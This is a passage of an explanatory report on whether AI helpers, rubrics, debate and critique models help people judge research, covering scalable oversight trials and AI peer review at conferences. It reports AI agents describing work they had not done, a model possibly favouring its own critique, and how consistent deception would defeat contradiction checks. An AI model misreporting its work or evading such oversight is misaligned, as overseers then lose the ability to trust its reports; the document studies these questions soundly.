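The training still improved accuracy when Tong and colleagues chose pairs of papers that shared a senior researcher, so author fame does not fully explain these results. It also improved accuracy on pairs about very similar topics. A version trained only on computer science also got better at predicting citations in mathematics and physics.

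These numbers are much higher than those from *TASTE*, but Scientific Judge predicts something different, which is whether other researchers will use, discuss or build on one paper more than another. In one example, it correctly chose a paper about a training algorithm over one about generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. This is a reasonable argument about influence, but it doesn't depend on whether either paper is right.

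Suppose the Slowstep paper had two versions, one with a sound proof and one with the gap in its second lemma. Both would have the same title and abstract, so Scientific Judge would have to give them the same rating. A judge could use such a prediction as one answer about importance, but only after other helpers had checked whether the results were true.

In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly papers gain citations, and noted that this measure favours improvements in algorithms and efficiency that many other projects can use. Slowstep would benefit because anyone who trains a neural network could try it. A careful study showing that many such methods do not work might prevent more wasted effort but receive fewer citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

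The choice of target matters more if developers train other systems on it. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the research, so the result shows only that the ideas looked more promising to AI models. An AI system trained this way could learn to write abstracts that attract attention without learning to do good research.

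### Criticisms that a rubric misses

Experts can also write down in advance what a good paper must achieve. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up research to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. An AI model turned these conditions into rubrics, which the scientists corrected. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed honesty checks, often because they described work the agent had not done.

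To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three of the AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and answer three questions. They then split the answers into separate criticisms. For each criticism, they checked whether the rubric had a relevant item and whether the AI model's assessment using the rubric matched the scientist's.

| Question for the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Same view, if covered |
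|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near your own paper in scientific quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The rubrics did well on major weaknesses, considering that the scientists approved them before seeing any of the AI-written papers. They did worse on quality and impact, which the averages in the table partly hide. Each is an average of the percentages for individual papers, so a paper with two criticisms counts as much as one with ten. If a rubric covers both criticisms of one paper and six out of ten of another, the average is 80%, although the rubric covers only 8 of the 12 criticisms, or 67%.

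Counting every criticism of quality and impact equally, the rubrics covered only 75% (55 of 73), because they missed the most on the papers that drew the most criticisms from scientists. The AI model agreed with the scientist on 35 of those 55. The rubrics therefore led to the scientist's view on fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact, compared with 78% of those about major weaknesses (104 of 133).

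The study started from the scientists' criticisms, so it didn't measure how often the rubrics flagged faults that a scientist would have considered unimportant. The rubrics could therefore be even worse at judging quality than the poor result shows.

### Citing earlier work without building on it

One criticism that the AI model got wrong shows why some questions are hard to write. The original paper was about predicting the forces between atoms with a method called SNAP, which describes each atom's surroundings using a fixed set of formulas. The scientist proposed replacing these formulas with a description that a model learns from data. An AI agent developed such a method and wrote a paper comparing it with SNAP and several others.

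The scientist objected that the paper only summarised earlier work and did not explain "how it motivated the present work". Two rubric items were meant to catch this. One covered whether published research supported the reasons for the method, and the other covered how seriously the paper engaged with that research. The AI model confidently judged that the paper did well on both, citing comparisons in three of the paper's sections.

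The scientist complained that the comparisons, though present, didn't explain why the new method took the form it did. The rubric's question was almost the right one, but the AI model answered the simpler question of whether the paper discussed earlier methods in detail.

Slowstep could have the same fault. It might state that one earlier method averages recent updates, that another shrinks every update on a fixed schedule, and that its own method shrinks updates that conflict. All three statements could be correct and properly cited. A better version would explain that averaging still lets one unusual batch of data push the network in a bad direction, and that a fixed schedule also slows down updates that agree. It would then present Slowstep's rule as an answer to both problems.

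A helper could turn this difference into narrower questions. Which earlier finding gives a reason for each choice in the method's design? Would the authors have chosen differently if that finding had been the opposite? A non-expert can check whether the paper gives a reason at all, and can often follow the argument from the reason to the choice. They would find it much harder to tell whether the reason is true, or whether the authors invented it after choosing the method. If developers rewarded a system for including such reasons, it could learn to add a plausible one for every choice.

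Other criticisms are harder to split into smaller questions. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story" and don't guide the reader through the findings. A checklist could include whether each section leads to the next, but a paper might meet every such item and still be confusing. Lee and colleagues conclude that rubrics can be used to check the conditions a scientist sets, but that experts still need to judge scientific merit.

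### Unspoken knowledge or disagreement

Helpers and rubrics do badly on importance, possibly because experts rely on knowledge that they can't put into questions. A chess master, for example, can see that a position is bad before working out why. The other main explanation is that experts disagree about importance, in which case there is no single right answer for the helpers to find.

Disagreement among experts clearly accounts for much of the difficulty. Before their discussions, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. Discussion did not solve this. Afterwards, researchers agreed with people outside their discussion 49% of the time overall, and 68% of the time when they reported strong confidence in their preference. Expert committees at NeurIPS also disagree about many papers, but they agree more often than chance.

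Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
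| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Decomposition could help with several of these reasons. A helper can quote the passage that somebody misread or find the earlier work that somebody didn't know about. Misreading and not knowing earlier work make up about a quarter of the total. Different expectations about facts are harder to resolve, because the evidence may not exist until somebody does the research. Asking the experts for each expectation separately would at least show the judge what they disagree about.

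More questions will not settle differences in weights. For those, the conference has to agree on a combination rule, as Cortes and Lawrence proposed.

But disagreement among experts can't be the whole explanation. In the 92 pairs that Baig and colleagues selected, experts agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model agreed with them 60% of the time. So the experts shared some view of what makes a good proposal that the models lacked, despite having the same written instructions. However, the gap between the 77% and Fable 5's result on proposals that answered different questions is only 8 points, which could be due to chance with so few pairs.

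Experts may also be able to explain a view they share. *TASTE* gave the models a general scoring guide and did not test a detailed list of questions about each proposal, so better questions might have closed some of the gap. The scientist who criticised the comparisons with SNAP could explain the fault clearly after reading the paper, and Lee and colleagues suggest turning such criticisms into new rubric items. The difficulty in this case was thinking of the right question in advance and getting a reliable answer to it.

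Scientific Judge offers some evidence that models can learn standards from examples without anyone writing them down. It learned from pairs of papers and the correct answers, with no list of what makes a paper influential. But GPT-5.4, which had no such training, was right 81.6% of the time on the same test, so a strong model may not need the examples. Scientific Judge also shares a weakness with proof verifiers trained only on their verdicts, because the reasons it gives may not be what its predictions depend on.

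*Into the Unknown* can't separate the two explanations, because only one scientist assessed each set of papers. When the AI model disagreed with that scientist about a paper's quality, another expert might have agreed with the model. In Afzal and colleagues' study, human reviewers reached the same conclusion about novelty only 62.8% of the time, so agreement of 64% to 69% with a single expert on quality could be near the limit of what is possible.

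A better experiment would have several experts assess the same papers independently. If they agreed with each other much more than with the rubric, they would share knowledge that the rubric lacked. The researchers could then ask them to explain their verdicts, turn the explanations into questions, and give them to non-experts with new papers. If the non-experts' verdicts moved closer to the experts', the knowledge could be put into questions. If they didn't, a conference would still need an expert for that part of the judgement, however well non-experts handled the rest.

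## Trials of people judging with AI help

AI helpers can find planted flaws, search for earlier work and run code, but this doesn't help a judge who dismisses their correct answers or believes their false ones. Researchers have tested whether AI help improves people's verdicts by having them judge the same kind of work with and without it. To score the verdicts, the researchers need to know the right answers.

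### Two designs and a baseline

One design, called sandwiching, takes a task that experts can do reliably and gives it to people who can't, with help from an AI whose ability lies somewhere between the two groups'. The experimenters then compare the less expert people's verdicts with the experts'. Leike (2024) points out in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the design stops working once a task is too hard for any expert.

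In the other design, someone edits a piece of work to plant a flaw in it, and judges look for the flaw with or without a helper. The experimenters don't need to know whether the original was good, because the edited version is almost certainly worse. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones. The judges also need to see some unedited work, since a judge who called everything flawed would catch every planted flaw.

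In both designs, a person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, which is a harder test than doing better than the person alone. A non-expert who is right 55% of the time can gain 20 percentage points by copying the answers of an AI system that is right 75% of the time. But the non-expert would also accept all of the AI's mistakes, so copying is useless for supervising it.

### OpenAI's critique experiments

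In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a short text. One, for example, described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, when the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, they also found the intended flaw about 50% more often.

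Most of the flaws that people reported with help came directly from the model's critiques. The task required no specialist knowledge, and the researchers counted the flaws people reported rather than their correct verdicts. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and a non-expert judge could do little with such a warning.

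*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and tried to make them subtle enough that an AI critic would miss them at least one time in three. The researchers used these bugs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code.

One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that someone could get around this check with a folder such as "/safedir2", which begins with the same characters.

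CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors did. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than those who worked alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but caught only about as many bugs as it did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code they were checking, so the trial did not test non-experts.

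OpenAI also tested whether critiques help people reach better verdicts, which contractors' preferences between critiques don't show. The contractors could also see a description of the real bug, which a judge wouldn't normally have. In the new test, people had to tell correct solutions to coding tasks from incorrect ones without running the code. The researchers already knew from automatic tests which solutions were correct. According to Leike, people did better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been due to chance.

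Leike also describes an attempt to make the work itself easier to check. OpenAI trained one model to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly and another to write wrong solutions that looked right. Both had to get their solutions accepted by a small model, which learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, people judged more accurately and took less time. When OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions.

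The model trained to be checkable also ended up much worse at mathematics than it could have been. Leike suggests letting a model work out the answer privately and then write a clear version, but OpenAI had not tried this.

### Debates and one-sided advice

Researchers have also tested debate with human judges. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an answer chosen by the experimenters. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser is right 50% of the time.

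*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews these trials. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, which made the judges' verdicts less accurate. McAleese and colleagues note that much of this early work used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. These judges lacked the text rather than the expertise, as in Ought's experiment with film reviews.

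Consultancy is an easy method to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, which a real AI system doesn't do. In open consultancy, the adviser defends the answer it believes. If judges are right 65% of the time after debates, they do better than they would by always agreeing with an adviser who is right half the time, but worse than by always agreeing with one who is right 75% of the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

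### Checking the AI or following it

An earlier trial, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had looked more promising. People who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that some people simply answered the questions they knew and followed the model on the rest.

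Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a person knows 20% of the answers, and the model is right on 75% of any set of questions. The person alone would be right on

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

of the questions, if they guessed whenever they didn't know. If they followed the model instead of guessing, they would be right on

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%

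which is better than either alone, although nobody has found a mistake in the model's reasoning. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that the participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right.

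In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions. For each one, they gave an initial answer, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's best arguments for both answers, which is similar to a one-round debate.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the research without AI help.

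| Study | Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Before any help | 55% |
| First | After talking to the AI | 69% |
| First | After reading both arguments and talking to the AI | 73% |
| First | The AI alone | 75% |
| Second | Own research, no AI | 73% |
| Second | AI's answer and own research | 74% |
| Second | AI's answer, AI-written questions and own research | 73% |
| Second | The AI alone | 75% |

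On average, people judging with AI help did not outperform the AI. In the first study, reading arguments for both answers did not significantly change people's overall accuracy, but it did make them right more often when the AI was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit from debate with weak AI models as judges, but those judges also did worse when the stronger model was right.

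Some people in the first study caught the AI's mistakes. In 72 cases, a person reached the right answer to a question the AI had earlier got wrong. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a system that deceives people consistently.

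The second study is closer to decomposition, because the AI-written questions divided the judgement into parts. One task was to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed only in whether they used "klaku" or "krixa", so the most important questions were what those words mean, which a non-expert can look up in a dictionary. Other questions were much vaguer, such as whether any idioms or nuances could affect the translation.

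These questions did not improve people's accuracy. People given the questions were as likely as the others to be persuaded by the AI's wrong answers, but were less persuaded by its right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so the result may reflect bad questions rather than a problem with dividing the judgement. The participants also had to find the answers themselves and had no rule for combining them.

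The other difficulty was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. After doing their own research, people became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any part of the AI's explanation made people more confident, whether or not that part settled the question. Similarly, a judge who confirms nine steps of Slowstep's proof may become surer of the tenth without checking it.

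Scores also varied much less among people who saw the AI's answer than among people who didn't. Of the ten who worked without AI, two got 90% and 88% of the questions right, better than all 106 people who had seen its answers, and two others got only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer first may help weak judges and hold back strong ones, but a group of ten is too small to establish this.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

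Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help avoid this problem. Participants recruited online, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. More reliable human raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences.

The helper was an AI fact-checker. It divided each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the sentence. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

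The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of people. Jain and colleagues therefore let people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest. The gain in overall accuracy is

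(share given to people) × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

which here is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. This raised the total from 87.7% to 89.3%.

This method helps only if people do better than the AI on some cases and the AI can identify cases where it is likely to be wrong. Both conditions are doubtful when non-experts judge research. If the AI flags a step in a proof as uncertain, a person who doesn't know the mathematics may only be able to guess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than either alone when the people were better.

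Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Each kind went to a different group of people, and another group had no help. The next table shows how four of the groups did when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
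| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| Two full AI explanations for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only search results with quotations significantly improved people's overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when they were right, but misled people when they were wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The opposing explanations, which resemble a one-round debate, had so little effect that people may have ignored them.

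In a further round, the majority vote of people who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is a rare case of people with AI help improving on an AI that was better than they were. Following the AI when unsure can't explain the improvement, because people were deciding the cases on which it did badly.

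The AI split its reasoning into parts, listing the claims in each sentence and assessing them separately. Yet people who saw this reasoning were not significantly more accurate overall than people without help. Answers to sub-questions can evidently persuade people of a wrong verdict as well as a right one. This suggests showing the judge Slowstep's formula beside the older one before telling them whether a helper thinks the method is new. It is less clear what to show for the second lemma, because a quotation from a proof means little to someone who can't follow the proof.

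By a later round, the participants had become better at checking facts without help, with individual accuracy on the full set rising from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A trial in which each person judges only a few papers could therefore overstate how much a helper would benefit experienced judges.

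### Teams checking social science papers

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) ran a trial using published research papers, which are much larger than sentences or multiple-choice questions. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and suggest and run up to two robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis.

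A third of the teams worked without AI, and another third could use ChatGPT however they liked. The remaining teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper or look at the data and code themselves. These teams were in a similar position to a judge who depends entirely on a helper.

The final version of the study, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, appeared in June 2026. It reports that 94% of human-only teams reproduced the results, compared with 91% of AI-assisted teams and 37% of AI-led teams. The organisers had already reproduced every result with only minimal changes to the code. A journal that rejected a paper whenever a team failed to reproduce its results would therefore have been wrong to reject it 6% of the time with human-only teams, 9% with AI-assisted teams and 63% with AI-led teams.

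AI help also made teams worse at finding major errors. According to the abstract of the earlier version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, human-only teams found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams, and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. The AI-assisted teams may have relied on ChatGPT to find problems instead of looking for them themselves, but the trial wasn't designed to find out why they found fewer.

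The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the result for AI-led teams is weak evidence about current AI agents. The trial doesn't show what non-experts could do, since all the participants were graduate students or more senior researchers. Every team had the same three tasks, so the trial didn't compare judging work in parts with judging it as a whole.

### Supervising an AI review

In peer review, the person who finds a fault usually also decides how much it should count. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose separating these jobs. Before a criticism could affect the decision, someone else would check whether it is supported by evidence, interprets the paper correctly, and identifies a fault serious enough to justify the criticism's influence.

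One trial of the procedure used a single paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. The four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the line for acceptance and 6 is just above. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score. Four new people, who could also consult the paper, read the critique and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

The new scores were much closer together, but this doesn't show they were better. All four people had read the same critique, which may have pulled their scores towards the middle, and only two looked at the paper. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought the procedure improved their work, and one thought it made their work worse.

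ChatGPT also read the four original reviews without their scores and inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from them. The reviewer who had given a 3 may have been harsher than their written criticisms justified, or ChatGPT may have been too generous. ChatGPT found problems in all four human reviews but none in its own critique, which it read as supporting an 8. It may favour its own work, so another system or a person should check a helper's criticisms.

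An experienced conference official saw all the results and rejected the paper, as ICLR had. Nobody knows whether this was the right decision. Three researchers and a doctoral student, all in AI security or machine learning, scored the paper, so the study doesn't show how non-experts would use such a critique. Wang and colleagues present the study as a test of whether the procedure is workable, not whether it improves decisions.

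### Trials that meet all three conditions

To test decomposition for non-experts, researchers must know the right answer, split the judgement into parts, and use judges who lack the relevant expertise.

| Trial | Were the judges non-experts? | Was the judgement in parts? | Did the researchers know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Yes, but the task needed no expertise | No | Yes, for planted flaws |
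| McAleese and colleagues | No, experienced programmers | No | Yes, for known bugs |
| OpenAI's test on mathematics solutions | The task needed little expertise | No | Yes |
| Debates about stories | They lacked the text, not expertise | No | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Yes | Yes, for the group with AI-written questions | Yes |
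| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Only in the AI's explanation | Yes, from more reliable raters |
| Brodeur and colleagues | No, researchers | Three tasks, the same for every team | Yes for the results; some coding errors |
| Wang and colleagues | No, researchers | Criticism and score were separate | No |

Only the second study by Recchia and colleagues clearly meets all three, and its AI-written questions didn't help. The trial by Jain and colleagues partly meets them. People in these two studies didn't judge research papers or use a fixed rule to combine a helper's answers, so the proposal to have non-experts judge papers this way has not been tested as a whole.

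*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised comparison in which people reproduced results from 20 papers with and without an agent based on GPT-5.4, a much more recent model than the one Brodeur and colleagues used. But the five evaluators were among the paper's own authors, and all had a master's degree in data science and experience with this kind of work.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial with 50 students, from senior undergraduates to doctoral students. Each will first review a paper without help and commit to that review. Half, chosen at random, will then receive AI feedback before writing a final report. Everyone will use the same structured form, and at least three experts will have assessed each paper independently.

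People who commit to a view before seeing the AI's may be less likely to follow it uncritically, as earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found. This may not be enough, since participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues also gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's. The planned trial uses expert opinion as its standard, but experts often disagree about papers. Planting flaws in some of the papers would give the trial a firmer standard.

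The plan describes the trial as a pilot that can't establish whether assisted students review as well as experts. Even a simpler result would need many verdicts. Suppose helpers raise the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 350

independent verdicts. With 25 students in each group, every student would have to judge 14 papers. The real number would be higher, because verdicts by the same student, or on the same paper, are not independent.

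## AI reviews at conferences and journals

Trials of AI help for people who judge research are still small, but AI systems already write many reviews of real papers, often without disclosure. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2026 in which a detector classified about 21% of the 76,139 reviews as entirely AI-written and more than half as showing some trace of AI. Detectors make mistakes, so these are rough estimates. The reviewers had about five papers each and two weeks to assess them. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of this work without pay and are tempted to automate it.

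Undeclared AI use makes it harder to know what counts as a human review. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording. The overlap also grew between reviews that the AI detector had not flagged, though some of those reviewers may have used AI without leaving traces in the text.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, a large AI conference, openly used AI reviews for its 2026 meeting, which received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes adding one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

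The system divided each review into five stages:

- **Story:** how the paper sets out its problem
- **Presentation:** whether the paper is clear
- **Evaluations:** whether the experiments are adequate
- **Correctness:** whether the mathematics and algorithms are right
- **Significance:** how the work compares with earlier research

The model could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web in the significance stage. Each stage received the results of the earlier ones, so a mistake in one stage could carry over to later ones. The system then combined the findings into a draft, checked it for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. A second AI check looked for problems such as revealing an author's identity, and a person inspected those it flagged as critical.

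To test the stages, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw at a time. They compared the system's reviews with reviews generated from a single request. Another model judged whether each review had identified the flaw.

| Type of flaw | Flaws planted | Found by a single request | Found by the matching stage | Found in the final review |
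|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Each stage was better than the other four at finding its own type of flaw, which suggests that dividing the work helped beyond making the system read the paper five times. But, as in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the stages' instructions and tools may explain part of the improvement. The test also doesn't show how many false alarms the system raised.

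Combining answers can lose information. The significance stage found 82 of the significance flaws, but only 69 appeared in the final review, so a judge who read only that review would have missed problems the system had already found. Giving the judge each stage's findings as well would avoid this, but the judge would have more to read.

### What authors and reviewers thought

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI and human reviews from −2 to 2. The next table shows how much more strongly they agreed with each statement about AI reviews than about human ones.

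| Statement about the review | Difference |
|---|---|
| It identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points people had not considered | +0.61 |
| It suggested improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| It contained technical errors | +0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

People therefore thought AI reviews found more errors but also made more of their own. A non-expert judge would find these mistakes, like the Paper Assistant Tool's false warnings, hard to dismiss.

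Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. It also measured what people thought of the reviews, not whether the reviews improved the conference's decisions.

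### AI reviews compared with paid experts

Conference reviewers are often overworked, so outperforming them is a fairly low standard. King and Worthington (2026) set a higher one in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* by using reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The data covered 134 human reviews of 124 drafts, ten of which had two reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

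Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every draft under two conditions. In the first, it received only the draft and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. In the second, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains the procedure:

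1. GPT-5.5 decided which of seven areas applied to the draft: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources.
2. It chose the better review overall and in each of those areas.
3. It also scored each review from 0 to 10.
4. It made every comparison twice, with the reviews in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

Three former editors of leading journals also each compared ten randomly selected pairs of reviews, without knowing who had written which. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) gives the main results.

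| Measure | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won, judged by GPT-5.5 | 132 of 134 | 0 of 134 |
| Choices by former editors | 26 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Incorrect claims about the draft | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5's choice depended on the order of the reviews. One of the paper's charts appears to show AI reviews winning all 134 pairs, and EconoTimes notes that the paper doesn't explain the difference. According to King and Worthington, AI reviews ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. They found no invented sources in the AI reviews.

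An obvious objection is that one AI model may prefer another's writing. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in this test and when only reviews of similar length were compared. But changing a review's style doesn't change what it criticises, so GPT-5.5 will still prefer Claude's review if both models give weight to the same things in a paper.

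The editors' choices are better evidence on this point, though there are only 30 of them. The editors had not read the drafts, and Heng Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that they could not properly judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper closely. Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, although he credits King and Worthington with many careful checks.

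The count of incorrect claims partly answers Li's objection, because it comes from checking the reviews against the drafts. A claim counted as incorrect if the draft contained evidence against it. An example is the claim that Slowstep tested its method on only one benchmark. But a reviewer's false claim that nobody uses the standard method any more might not be counted, because the draft might contain nothing about this. Claims that nobody could verify stayed in the totals but did not count as errors.

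More importantly, these reviews were advice to authors. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a draft suits a particular journal, and nobody in the experiment decided whether to accept or reject a paper. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the advice improved the papers. A review with 20 correct suggestions can be excellent for an author but leave a non-expert judge unsure whether any of them justifies rejecting the paper.

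### Conflicting results from journals

King and Worthington cite two recent comparisons of AI and human reviews of journal manuscripts, which reached opposite conclusions. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

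Both results can be right, because the first comparison was based on the points reviewers raised and the second on editors' ratings. A clear, well-organised review can get a high rating even if another reviewer raises a wider range of problems. Different models and prompts could also explain the disagreement.

Authors don't always share the editors' preference. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors know their papers better than anyone, but they also have a reason to prefer reviews that ask for less work.

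### Scoring each criticism

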